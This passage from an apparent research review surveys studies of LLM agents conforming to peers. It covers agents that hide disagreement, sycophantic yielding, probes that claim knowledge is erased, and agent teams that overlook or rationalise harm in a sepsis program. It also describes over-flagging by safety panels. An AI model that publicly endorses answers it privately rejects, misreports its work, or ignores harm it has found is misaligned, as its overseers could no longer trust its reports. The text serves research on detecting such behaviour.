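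Agents that had never answered before also represented the bridge while giving the peers' answer, with scores from 0.21 to 0.50. "Retention" is a misleading word for this, because these agents had no earlier answer to retain. They worked out a correct step towards the right answer while writing the wrong one, which isn't the same as privately keeping an opinion.

The landmark questions are the easiest to explain but contribute little to the results. No agent gave in on them in three of the models, and only 14 did in Qwen3.6-27B. Most of the evidence comes from questions about people's birthplaces and universities. All of it comes from facts the model reliably knew, which made up between 3% and 9% of the collection.

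Agents that gave in also represented the bridge behind the *peers'* answer. Its score was 0.40 in Qwen3.5-4B, 0.21 in Gemma and 0.16 in Qwen3.6-27B, compared with at most 0.03 when a peer only mentioned the wrong answer in passing. So when agents publicly agreed, their activations contained, on average, some of both sides of the argument and not just their own, though Ni and Zou did not test whether single agents represented both at once.

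The signal is also weak. With a cutoff of 10 tokens instead of 100, retention fell to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the other models. For Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, Ni and Zou had picked layers where the Jacobian lens did better than the logit lens on separate development questions. They chose Gemma's layers without looking at the logit lens, and the Jacobian lens still scored higher there, 0.24 to 0.05. But the Jacobian lens's advantage depends on the cutoff. When they compared ranks without one, the logit lens also put Gemma's original bridge above the control, by slightly more than the Jacobian lens did.

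### Pushing the agent back towards its answer

Ni and Zou tested whether agents that had given in could still use the original bridge by adding the lens's direction for it to their residual stream. In the Sagrada Familia example, this would mean adding the direction for "Spain" and checking whether "Madrid" became the most likely answer. Qwen3.5-4B returned to its original answer in 41% of cases, compared with 8% when they added the direction for a control bridge. For Qwen3.6-27B the figures were 19% and 9%. Gemma returned to its original answer at most 4% of the time, and Llama never did. Adding the direction for the original answer itself restored that answer in 66% to 98% of cases, depending on the model, so the method could change answers in all four models.

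In the two Qwen models, the later layers can still produce the right answer from the bridge. The figures are for the injection strength that worked best, chosen afterwards. They don't show that the agent was withholding its answer, because an agent that had sincerely changed its mind might also respond to the injection.

Ni and Zou also let three copies of each model debate freely and looked for agents that knew the fact, answered correctly at first and then adopted a peer's wrong answer. Only Llama produced enough of these agents to analyse. The 29 agents had a retention score of 0.20, much higher than Llama's 0.03 with scripted peers and about the same as for agents that had kept their answer against a wrong peer.

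Ni and Zou gave each agent an internal vote for whichever candidate answer ranked best in the Jacobian lens. If debating agents often suppress correct answers, the most common internal vote should be more accurate than the most common stated answer. After one round of discussion, it was no more accurate in any model.

| Model | Stated votes | Internal votes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76% | 71% |
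| Qwen3.6-27B | 78% | 70% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 81% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71% | 69% |

The exception was in rounds two and three, when Qwen3.6-27B's stated votes fell to 30% and 44% while its internal votes stayed between 66% and 69%. Conformity did not cause the drop, since only two of the 648 agents that had been right in round one adopted a peer's answer, while 414 switched to an answer no peer had given. Ni and Zou could not explain the drop.

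Either these debates contained little suppressed knowledge, or the lens is too noisy to recover it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it gives no reason to expect that counting internal votes with this method would lead to better decisions.

### Why a missing signal proves little

In a simpler first test, Ni and Zou gave agents multiple-choice questions and looked for the letter of each agent's original answer in its activations. Among agents that gave in to the group, that letter ranked first only about 6% of the time, which looks like good evidence that the agents had been persuaded.

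A control experiment ruled out that interpretation. A coordinator told agents which letter to report regardless of what they thought, so the letter they wrote was known to differ from the one they preferred. The readout ranked the preferred letter first in 0 of 1,000 cases. Since it missed these known disagreements, its failure to detect disagreement in agents that gave in is not evidence that they agreed.

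The bridge is a better target, but it has a similar limitation. When a coordinator ordered agents to state a wrong answer "regardless of what they believe", retention was 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and between 0.00 and 0.04 for the other models. The same models had scored between 0.48 and 0.79 when answering alone. An agent following an order doesn't need to work out the right answer, so there may be nothing to find in its activations. A low score could therefore come from an agent that changed its mind or from one that just repeated what it heard. Llama's score of 0.03 is consistent with either explanation, and hiding its earlier answer raised the score to 0.25.

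A high score is harder to explain away, because neither the original bridge nor the control appears in the conversation, except where a university's name contains its city, as a few do. The model must therefore have worked the bridge out. This absence matters because knowledge that seems hidden can sometimes be read from the text. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that when models write out answers, ten simple features of the visible text matched or beat readouts from activations.

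However, a model can represent a premise without believing it or the answer it supports. It may compute "Spain" whenever it reads "Sagrada Familia", whatever it goes on to conclude. Similarly, an agent asked which country someone was born in may correctly represent the city as Strasbourg but become convinced that Strasbourg is in Germany. It has then kept the premise and sincerely changed its answer. Ni and Zou accept this limit and use "dissent" only for the represented premise. Asking the same agents for a hidden answer would show whether those with high scores are also more likely to disagree in private.

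### Where peer disagreement takes effect

Kumarappan and Mujoo (*Not Just RLHF*, 2026) looked for the layers at which peers' messages change a model's answer. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 400 humanities questions that it answered correctly and confidently on its own, such as what Kant thought was good without qualification (a good will). For each question, three other models wrote arguments for the same wrong answer, and the prompt included these arguments and a statement that all three models agreed.

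The main method, *activation patching*, uses two runs of the model, one on the question alone and one with the peers' messages. It copies the residual stream from the first run into the second at a single layer, at the position where the answer begins, and lets the remaining layers finish. The peers' messages had cut the average probability of the right answer by 0.76. Copying at layers 10 to 12 restored none of this. Copying at layer 14 restored 0.29, at layer 16 restored 0.67, and at layer 18 or later restored nearly all of it.

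Copying at layer 12 fails because later layers can still take in information from the peers' messages and change the answer again. These changes are complete by layer 18, so the peers' influence must reach the answer between layers 14 and 18, out of 32. The same window appeared in Mistral-7B. Kumarappan and Mujoo also found that attention accounts for almost all of this effect and the MLPs for almost none. This is partly because only attention can carry information from a peer's message to the position of the answer. A sound argument would also have to affect the answer through attention, so the location of the effect can't be used to tell persuasion from compliance.

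They also broke the activations at layer 19 into features and reset those that the peers' messages had changed most. On a sample of 50 questions, restoring the features that had weakened cut the probability of the wrong answer by 15.6 percentage points, while suppressing those that had strengthened cut it by only 2.3 points. Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that pressure mostly weakens the model's usual processing of the question rather than switching on a special circuit for agreeing. But resetting both kinds of feature raised the probability of the right answer by only 3.5 points, and most of the remaining probability taken from that wrong answer went to other wrong answers. These features apparently don't contain a complete right answer that the model doesn't output.

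The statement that everyone agreed had a larger effect than the arguments. Three anonymous arguments without that statement produced what Kumarappan and Mujoo call *yield* on 35.75% of questions, and adding it raised yield to 81%. Yield was 75.75% when the prompt named the peers, and 97.75% when the prompt presented the peers' messages as the model's own earlier replies. Replacing one of the three named peers with one that argued for the right answer cut yield from 75.75% to 5.25%.

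"Yield" is the share of questions on which activations at layer 25 are closer to the average for the wrong letter than to the average for the right one. It is another internal readout, not the share of questions the model got wrong. Prompts ended with "The correct answer is (", and removing those words lowered yield under four unanimous peers from 80% to 68%, even after recalibration. Calibrating on 2,000 questions instead of 400 lowered it further, to 49%. Roughly one in five arguments accidentally supported the right answer, and dropping the affected questions raised yield with named peers to 85%.

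### Is the right answer erased?

Some studies of sycophancy find that the right answer disappears from the model's activations, while others find that the activations still indicate that a claim is false.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven models prompts in which a user said "I believe the right answer is" followed by a wrong letter. The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. In Llama-3.1-8B, the logit lens normally shows the right answer scoring higher than the others from about layer 16. With the user's opinion in the prompt, the right answer never gained a strong lead, and the user's answer scored higher from about layer 19.

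In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) report a more drastic effect. They asked medical exam questions with a hint that a board-certified physician favoured a wrong option. They also trained *probes*, which are small classifiers that take activations as input, to identify the right answer on the same questions without hints. In Gemma-2-9B, on questions where the hint changed the model's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% after a late layer, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Joswin and colleagues call this erasure of the model's knowledge. The accuracy of Kumarappan and Mujoo's probes also fell below chance, to 18.75% with named peers.

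Accuracy so far below chance is suspicious, because a probe with no information should be right about a quarter of the time. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, suggests that the probe may be detecting the answer the model is about to write rather than the right answer. The two are the same when the model answers correctly, so a probe trained on such cases could learn to detect either one. If it learns to detect the answer the model is about to write, it will point to the wrong option when the model gives in, even if the activations still encode the right answer.

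Jayabahu tested this in a game where a model should tell an ally a secret bit, 0 or 1, and tell a rival the opposite. A perfect probe scores 1 and a random one 0.5. A probe trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals, while a probe trained on both kinds scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as much training data, and the prompt stated the secret bit, so this probe may only have been reading a stored copy of it. Still, a below-chance score is not enough to show that the model has erased the truth.

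Kumarappan and Mujoo trained their probes only on questions the model had answered correctly, so the objection applies fully to those probes. It applies to Joswin and colleagues' probes wherever the model was right without a hint. One of their examples also counts against complete erasure. When asked to reason step by step about a diabetic patient, Gemma correctly worked out that bicarbonate would be low, but then chose the physician's option, in which it was high.

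Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that models internally detect that a claim is false even when they agree with it. Pandey ranked attention heads, the units that make up each attention layer, by how differently they responded to true and false statements, and again by how differently they responded to users making true and false claims. Across twelve models, between 40% and 87% of the top heads appeared in both rankings. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with false claims from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging isolated statements went from 69% to 70%. These heads therefore reduce agreement with false claims but aren't essential for telling true from false.

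This evidence does not fully support the paper's title. The second ranking compares prompts containing false claims with prompts containing true ones, not replies that agree with replies that resist. Since Gemma-2-2B usually resisted, the error signal could come mainly from cases where the model disagreed. Measuring the signal only in replies that endorsed the false claim would settle this.

*Not One Belief* (2026), by contrast, found evidence against a stable internal record of the truth. In conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, the readings of a fixed truth probe shifted with whichever answer the model kept. However, the probe could instead have been tracking the answer, as in Jayabahu's game.

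| Study | Source of pressure | What the readout looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | a user | the right option | never gains a strong lead |
| Joswin and colleagues | a physician's reported view | the right option | below chance after a late layer |
| Kumarappan and Mujoo | three peers | the right option | below chance at the last layer |
| Pandey | a user | a sign that the claim is false | present |
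| *Silent Dissent* | three peers | an unstated step towards the right answer | present, except in Llama with its earlier answer visible |

The first three studies look for an answer letter just before the model writes one, when a competing letter is most likely to displace it, while the last two look for something the model doesn't have to write. The results may conflict less than the words "erased" and "know" suggest, because a model could lose the signal for the letter B and still represent the facts that make B right. A direct test would look for all three kinds of signal in the same model on the same questions.

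The source of pressure also matters. In the study by Wang and colleagues, users described themselves as beginners or professors, and this claimed expertise hardly affected agreement. Claimed expertise greatly affected agreement in the study by Joswin and colleagues, who attributed the hint to a third person and placed it after the question.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, come closest to a measurement that could distinguish playing along with a claim from accepting it. They put false facts in the prompt and used the Jacobian lens to count words such as "false" and "wrong" in the activations of Qwen3-8B. In the original model, these words appeared well above their usual level when it processed text written as if the false fact were true. After Sutradhar and Roger trained the model on documents that presented thousands of other false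 facts as true, it used new false facts as if they were its own knowledge, and the words almost disappeared.

The original model's result shows that the lens can detect an unspoken objection, so finding none after training is stronger evidence that there is none than the same result from an untested readout would be. It still doesn't prove that the model believes the fact. Nobody has applied this count to agents in a debate, where it might help show whether an agent has come to believe the group's answer or is only endorsing it publicly.

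All these readouts depend on questions with a right answer. Pandey found that when models agreed with opinions, they used many of the same attention heads as for factual questions, but the signal pointed in an almost unrelated direction. A reviewer's preference for proposal B is an opinion, so a truth signal may not show whether its praise for proposal A is sincere.

### Does preference training cause the problem?

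Developers first train a *base model* only to predict text. They then fine-tune it to follow instructions and to produce replies that people prefer. Training for preferred replies often uses *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which many researchers blame for sycophancy.

If RLHF were the main cause of yielding, base models should hardly yield. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared base models with their fine-tuned versions in four model families. The table gives each version's yield, in per cent, on questions it answered confidently when alone.

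| Family | Named peers, base | Named peers, fine-tuned | Own earlier replies, base | Own earlier replies, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.9 | 75.8 | 100.0 | 97.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.2 | 87.2 | 96.3 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.5 | 15.2 | 56.9 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8 | 8.3 | 92.1 | 43.2 |

On questions that both versions of a model answered confidently, the base model yielded to peers at least as much as the preference-trained version in 10 of 12 comparisons. A model can therefore abandon a right answer when peers contradict it, even without preference training. Wang and colleagues likewise found sycophancy in older models such as OPT and Pythia, which had no preference training.

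Base and fine-tuned models may still yield for different reasons. A base model continues documents, and in a document where three speakers have answered A, a fourth A is likely. A fine-tuned model might instead yield because it has learned that people reward agreement. Both could yield at similar layers, since peers' messages reach the answer through attention in either case. The comparison also covers all the fine-tuning at once, so it can't isolate the effect of preference training. In Mistral, yielding to named peers rose from 58% to 87% after fine-tuning.

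Comparisons between models whose training differs less suggest that the effect of training on agreement depends on what developers reward. Meta built Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B on the same base model and changed only the later training. Pandey found that agreement with users' false claims fell from 39% in Llama-3.1 to 3.5% in Llama-3.3. Other developers trained Mistral-7B on preferences to make Zephyr-7B, which agreed 3.6 times as often as Mistral-7B. When Pandey trained two models to prefer correct replies over sycophantic ones, the rate fell from 28% to 2% in one and from 52% to 28% in the other.

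Preference training can evidently greatly strengthen or weaken the tendency, but some of it exists beforehand. Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that designers should build dissent into groups rather than rely on better training. The drop between the two Llama models is a reason to keep working on training too. However, that result involves a single user, and a model that has learned to contradict a user may still defer to three agreeing peers.

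The cause of yielding to the group may also differ from the cause of a public-private gap. A base model that copies the majority in public would probably copy it in private too. Fine-tuning gives a model a consistent character, and perhaps also a view to hold back. Gurnee and colleagues found traces of this with the Jacobian lens. When they started a fine-tuned model's reply with words that went against its preferences, an unspoken "BUT" appeared in its activations. Asking base and fine-tuned versions of one model the same questions in public and in private would show whether fine-tuning widens the gap even where it reduces yielding.

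## Review panels and working teams of agents

Developers use groups of agents to check code, judge submissions and build software. Unlike the agents in most laboratory debates, members of these groups may hold different information, do different parts of the job, or have to approve work before it goes ahead. Such a group can let a bad result through without any agent objecting, and often none of them is hiding an opinion.

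### Panels that score before and after discussion

Some review procedures already record each member's independent judgement. In *CollabEval* (2026), a procedure for grading model outputs, each judge first rates an output alone and gives a confidence score and a justification. The judges then share these and revise their ratings in turn. The discussion ends when they agree, when their ratings stop changing or when they run out of rounds. If they still disagree, a final judge decides.

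*Discuss More, Comment Less* (2026) describes a similar procedure for reviewing research papers. Six agents each write up to three comments before seeing anyone else's, which is meant to reduce conformity. The other five then say whether they agree with each comment, disagree with it or think it needs improvement. The program discards any comment that at least three of them oppose. The agents can keep, revise or withdraw the rest.

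A judge that raises its rating after reading the others, or a reviewer that withdraws a comment, may have changed its mind or may only be going along with the group. Neither procedure asks for a private answer at the same time, which would show which happened and take only one more call per agent. The judges in *CollabEval* also see earlier revisions before making their own, so a cascade could start among them, and the resulting agreement would cause the program to stop.

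Seeing peers' verdicts can lead a panel's majority to the wrong answer. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026), six models judged whether items were harmful, and the majority decided. When peers were present but silent, the majority wrongly flagged 43.0% of harmless cases, compared with 56.5% for the average reviewer. When peers asserted the wrong answer, the majority flagged all 1,483 harmless cases.

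Four of the six reviewers almost always followed a peer's call to flag an item, but only Qwen2.5-7B followed as readily when a peer called an item safe. A general tendency to agree would work in both directions, so these reviewers may have treated a warning as a reason for caution. The result is therefore less worrying for panels that approve proposals, where false agreement would mean passing something the reviewers doubted. Two reviewers also changed most of their verdicts on harmless items when peers were present but silent, so peers' statements did not cause every change.

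*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) tests whether peer discussion changes a judge's rating by showing the judge the same answer with and without that discussion. Since the answer is the same, its quality can't explain a change in the rating. Like the safety panel, this test measures influence on a rating, not whether the judge privately holds a different rating from the one it gives.

### Auditors who exist only in the prompt

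Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, argue that models sometimes work out the right answer and then deliberately give a wrong one to please a group. They asked three models to find an identification code by linking three facts scattered through system logs. The prompt always included a wrong code, presented as a preliminary guess. In most conditions, they also told the model that named AI auditors would check its work and, if there were two or more, that the auditors had unanimously agreed on the wrong code.

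One model read a claim about a consensus. No live group took part, and the auditors wrote nothing. Shehata and Li placed the puzzle inside text from three benchmarks, including SWE-bench, a collection of software problems, but the models did not fix or review any software.

The table shows GPT-5.4's results with the SWE-bench text. Another model scored GPT-5.4's written reasoning from 1 to 5 for how many of the three facts it cited and how clearly it identified and rejected the wrong code.

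| Auditors | Claimed consensus | Right answer | Adopted the wrong code | Facts cited | Conflict noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 100% | 0% | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| 1 | no | 97% | 3% | 5.00 | 4.88 |
| 2 | yes | 23% | 74% | 3.40 | 1.63 |
| 3 | yes | 30% | 68% | 3.63 | 1.47 |
| 5 | yes | 37% | 60% | 3.56 | 1.52 |

Shehata and Li take the score for facts cited, divide it by five, and call the result internal validity. With two auditors, internal validity is 0.68, and subtracting the accuracy of 0.23 leaves a gap of 0.45. They interpret this gap as the model knowing the answer and concealing it.

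However, 0.68 is an average reasoning score, not the share of runs in which GPT-5.4 found the right code. Reasoning that cites no facts still scores 1 out of 5, or 0.2. If every correct run scored 5, the incorrect ones averaged about 2.9. Half of the incorrect runs might have cited all three facts and half none, or most might have cited one or two. Only incorrect runs that cited all three facts could contain a finished derivation followed by the wrong answer, and the averages don't show how many of those there were.

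The scores for noticing the conflict fell from 4.84 to 1.63, where 1 means that the reasoning missed it entirely. This is also evidence against deliberate concealment, because a model that knowingly reported the wrong code would have to notice the conflict, although it might not write that down.

With text from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, GPT-5.4 scored only 1.07 for facts cited, even with no auditors and every answer correct. Shehata and Li accept that their measure doesn't work there, because the model solves the puzzle without writing out the steps. *RAudit* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which reasoning looked rigorous but had the same bias as the conclusion, so comparing the two would reveal no disagreement.

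The results depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never adopted the wrong code. With two auditors, Gemini 3.1 Pro adopted it in 17% of runs with the SWE-bench text and 28% with the GAIA text. The order in which the prompt named the auditors also mattered. GPT-5.4 was right 21% of the time when Claude came before GPT and 31% when GPT came first.

Shehata and Li also propose a formula for how accuracy falls as social pressure rises:

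accuracy = *S*₀ × e^(−*HL*/γ)

*S*₀ is the accuracy without auditors, *H* is the difficulty of the task, γ is the model's resistance, and *L* is the total pressure from the auditors. These results can't test the formula, because Shehata and Li assume that accuracy falls with pressure and then use accuracy to infer the pressure. But accuracy rose from 23% to 37% between two and five auditors, which they say could be because the prompt named different models.

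The paper's title refers to the bystander effect, people's tendency to do less when others are there to act. One auditor with no stated opinion changed accuracy by at most four percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and text. The claimed consensus therefore seems to matter more than the presence of an auditor. But the experiment had no condition with several auditors who had not yet agreed, so the number of auditors could also have contributed.

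In the ninth combination, GPT-5.4 with text from a benchmark of long conversations, a single auditor cut accuracy from 98% to 25%. The model adopted the wrong code in only 7% of those runs, so most of the failures were not agreement of any kind.

### Evidence that never reaches the group

A team can agree on the wrong answer because no member has enough evidence to disagree. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 tasks where this can happen. In one, four agents must choose whether to evacuate people across a bridge to West City, through a tunnel to East Town, or to North Hill. The facts known to all four make North Hill look worst, because a mudslide has blocked its walking trails and its school offers little privacy.

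Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't. These facts are that the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a fire is blocking the truck. Together, they rule out the bridge and the tunnel. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

Across 15 models, groups whose members each had only some of the facts were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. On three of the tasks, accuracy rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% after for human groups, and from 0.8% to 23.3% for GPT-4.1 agents. When given all the facts, people scored 60.4% and GPT-4.1 scored 73.3%.

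Agents could use the missing facts once someone disclosed them, so the main problem was getting the facts into the discussion. An agent that recommends West City because it doesn't know about the dam is giving its honest view, and it would probably give the same answer in private. In Harvey's story, by contrast, each person already knew the decisive fact, that they didn't want to go.

Mansuri and colleagues used HiddenBench and asked agents for their private answers. Agents publicly abandoned their earlier private answer for the majority's less often there than on the study's three other tasks. Each private fact in HiddenBench rules out an option, which gives the agent that holds it a clear reason to speak up. In the hiring task, one finding changes the count by only one. Agents switched most often on the medical task, where most private facts are neutral and even the decisive one is weak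 evidence against the shared case description. An agent reviewing code may likewise find it easier to report a failing test than a general doubt about the design.

They also divided team performance into two parts: how often the team shared enough evidence to settle the question, and how often it then answered correctly. GPT-4o-mini shared enough evidence more often than the reasoning models but used it less well. A team that shares enough evidence in half of its rounds and then answers correctly 80% of the time would be right about 40% of the time, even if no agent concealed an opinion.

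An earlier version of the study by Li and colleagues tested whether telling agents to disagree would improve their accuracy. Groups of GPT-4.1 agents discussed three tasks under five instructions, ranging from "Aim to reach a consensus" to "Reject all attempts at agreement." The share of individual agents with the right answer rose from 17.8% under the most cooperative instruction to 33.9% under the most hostile. The share of groups with a correct majority peaked at 20.0% under a moderately cooperative instruction and fell to zero under the most hostile.

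The rise in individual accuracy may not reflect better reasoning, since agents can contradict one another without sharing the information only they have. In the emergency task, an agent choosing at random among the three places would be right a third of the time. Agents told to oppose every claim may have spread across the options. That would raise the number of right answers when nearly everyone had been wrong, but it would also prevent a majority.

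Knop, Hendriks and Sturm (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collaboration*, compared groups of agents with groups of people using *interaction process analysis*, which classifies each contribution by its function, such as asking for an opinion or agreeing. When an agent asked its peers for their opinions, they quickly agreed and skipped the stage in which human groups usually develop and criticise an idea. Skipping that stage could keep facts out of a discussion. Knop and colleagues attribute this "affirmation-first" pattern to how the agents interact, not to interpersonal pressure.

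That explanation is plausible, but classifying messages can't show whether an agent that quickly agreed would have chosen something else in private. Similar wording is also weak evidence that agents share a judgement. In *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (2025), agents labelling text used increasingly similar words over several rounds of discussion, but they could have copied one another's phrasing without changing their opinion of the text.

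### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

When agents divide up a project, each may do its own part well and leave the finished product to someone else. Social psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied it by having Claude agents build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In some runs one agent did all the work. In others a manager divided the program into eight modules and gave each to a different coder, and the coders could message one another only if the team had a group chat.

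The agents had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the budget allowed them to treat at most 14 of the 100 test patients, but 28 had sepsis. No program could meet both goals, and Srinivasan and colleagues compared the trade-offs that single agents and teams chose.

Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A model's results on one task are evidently a poor guide to how its teams will do on another.

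A separate model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, discovered that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents, even though any of the nine agents could have done them. Agents that discovered harm sometimes passed responsibility to another agent, explained the harm away, or ignored it.

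The next table shows how much of the gap these behaviours might explain. The middle column gives the estimated percentage-point gain in sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team. The last column gives the gain that remains after accounting for testing, discovery and attempted fixes.

| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team | Gain left after accounting for checking and fixing |
|---|---|---|
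| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Differences in checking and fixing account for 84% of the single agent's advantage. This is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility but not proof, because Srinivasan and colleagues did not randomly assign which runs included program testing. Agents that tested more may also have been more cautious in other ways. The model reading the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have affected its judgements, though it had to support them with quotations. In the recommender task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

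Peer review did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving every coder a separate reviewer, having coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. But making one coder responsible for overall safety, with authority to change any file, often helped. The most reliable arrangement also had the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements. Similar measures helped teams of Opus 4.1 agents write more ethical consulting proposals.

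### Why this can look like false agreement

In a team of eight coding agents, one that wrote only the module that reads patient records may never have judged whether the whole program was safe. If all eight finish their modules and none objects, the team appears to endorse the program, but an agent that never formed an opinion of the whole program isn't concealing one.

A coder that notices missed patients and says another coder should deal with them is avoiding responsibility, but it has reported the problem openly. A coder that persuades itself the misses are acceptable may sincerely approve of the program. A coder that still thought the program unsafe but told the manager it was ready would be falsely agreeing. Srinivasan and colleagues don't report how often this happened, and they didn't design their measures to detect it.

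Researchers could distinguish these cases by privately asking each agent, at the end of each run, whether it had tested the complete program and whether it would approve it. If an agent that had publicly approved the program privately said it would not, that would suggest false agreement, while "I haven't checked" would suggest diffusion of responsibility. The two problems need different remedies, since revealing everyone's private opinion might break a false agreement but would do little for a team in which nobody had formed an opinion.

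In people, the two can occur together. John Darley and Bibb Latané, who studied why witnesses to emergencies fail to help, thought bystanders leave it to others to act and take one another's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. The second is a form of pluralistic ignorance. Coders in the sepsis teams with a group chat could have misread one another this way, but those in the ordinary teams had little chance to, because they could not exchange messages.

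### Judging a discussion without an answer key

Many working groups face questions with no agreed answer, such as which planning policy a city should adopt. *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how agents reach a decision. Agents rate their support for a statement from −2 to 2 in each round, and another model scores the quality of their reasoning from 0 to 1.

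Suppose three agents rate a proposal −1, −1 and 2. In the next round, the first two both move to 1, with reasoning scored at 0.8, and the third stays at 2. Four measures describe the change:

- *Engagement* is the average change in rating, weighted by the quality of the reasoning. Here it is (0.8 × 2 + 0.8 × 2 + 0)/3, or about 1.07.
- *Responsiveness* reflects how often agents move towards the others' previous average, again weighted by quality. The first two agents both did so.
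- *Influence asymmetry* is 0 when all agents have equal influence and 1 when one agent has all of it. It is 1 here, because all the movement was towards the third agent.
- *Balance* is low when most of the convergence happens in a single round, or when the spread of opinion keeps growing and shrinking.

These measures would flag a group that suddenly went along with one member, but they would give the same scores if that member had convinced the others with an excellent argument. If the first two agents still privately rated the proposal −1, the calculation would not show it.

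Pitre and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of debates about city planning and politics and choose the one with the better deliberation. The debate they chose had the higher average score on the four measures 70% to 75% of the time, while whether the agents reached consensus predicted the choice only 51% to 57% of the time. Some of the measures' success comes from the instructions, which told people to consider engagement, responsiveness, fairness of influence and coherence.

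On questions with a right answer, debates that scored highly on these measures recovered from a wrong initial majority 74% of the time, compared with 40% for low-scoring debates. Recovery also partly overlaps with the measures themselves, because a group can't recover unless its members change their answers, and engagement counts those changes.

Two further measures use agents' satisfaction with the outcome, which is closer to a private rating. In debates about opinions, Pitre and colleagues asked agents how satisfied they were with a statement. For multiple-choice questions, they treated agreement with peers as satisfaction, so an agent that gave up a right answer to join the majority would count as more satisfied.

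### What real review adds

None of these studies compared agents' public and private ratings in a deployed system. The sepsis teams did the most realistic work, but nobody asked them for private ratings. Mansuri and colleagues collected private answers, but their agents were solving constructed tasks. It is therefore still unclear how often deployed review agents endorse work they privately rate lower, though companies may have measured this without publishing the results.

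Real reviewers often share more context than the agents in these experiments. Everyone checking a code change may read the same author's description, test results and earlier comments. If the description wrongly says the change affects only the page layout, all of them may overlook a security flaw. They would then agree in private too, so hidden ratings would not reveal the problem. The shared context could also include one reviewer's early approval, which might influence the others.

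Knowing who wrote the code could also affect an agent's public rating. A reviewing agent may know that a senior engineer wrote the code, or that the code's author will review the agent's own work next. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues found large differences between public and off-the-record answers when a senior colleague had power over the agent's character, so knowing the code's author might have a similar effect. Shehata and Li varied the names of the auditors, but not whose work the model was checking. An experiment could show agents the same code under different authors' names and ask for public and hidden ratings each time.

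In real reviews, comments are also separate from approval. A reviewer can write that a function is badly designed and still approve the change because it fixes an urgent fault. The reviewer has stated its doubts and judged that the change should go ahead anyway, so the approval isn't false agreement. Researchers who record only "approve" or "reject" can't distinguish this from hidden disagreement, so they would need to ask the reviewer separately how good the work is and whether to accept it.

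Someone must also give final approval, and reviewers who know this may check less carefully because they expect that person to catch mistakes. Reviewers in some of the sepsis teams approved individual modules, but that did not make anyone responsible for the complete program. The teams with a safety lead came closer to having final approval, because one agent had to make sure the whole program met the safety goal.

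## Ways to detect false agreement and to prevent it

False agreement is easier to test for in agents than in people. People remember what they said a minute ago, so asking them a question twice partly tests whether they want to look consistent. A program can return an agent to the same point in a discussion any number of times, and the agent won't remember the other attempts.

### A test in six steps

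Suppose ten agents have to choose between proposals A and B.

1. Each agent rates both proposals and chooses one before reading anything from the others. These are the independent ballots.
2. The agents discuss the proposals.
3. Each agent makes a public statement that ends with a choice of A or B. Requiring a choice stops agents from hedging or changing the subject.
4. In a separate call, the program sends the agent the same text as in step 3, except for the sentence about who will read the reply. This produces the hidden answer.
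5. In another call, the agent estimates how many of the ten would choose A in private.
6. As a re-asking control, the program repeats the call from step 3 word for word.

The replies from steps 4 to 6 never enter the discussion. If the public prompt includes an agent's own earlier answer, the hidden prompt must include it too, because leaving it out can greatly change how often an agent gives in. An ordinary debate in which ten agents each answer once and revise twice takes 30 calls. Steps 4 to 6 add another 30 if the program runs them only at the end.

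Suppose that over many discussions, agents publicly endorse A 200 times, and in 50 of those cases the hidden answer is B. Repeating the public question to the same audience also produces B in 30 of the 200 cases. The audience therefore accounts for only about 20 of the endorsements, or 10% rather than 25%.

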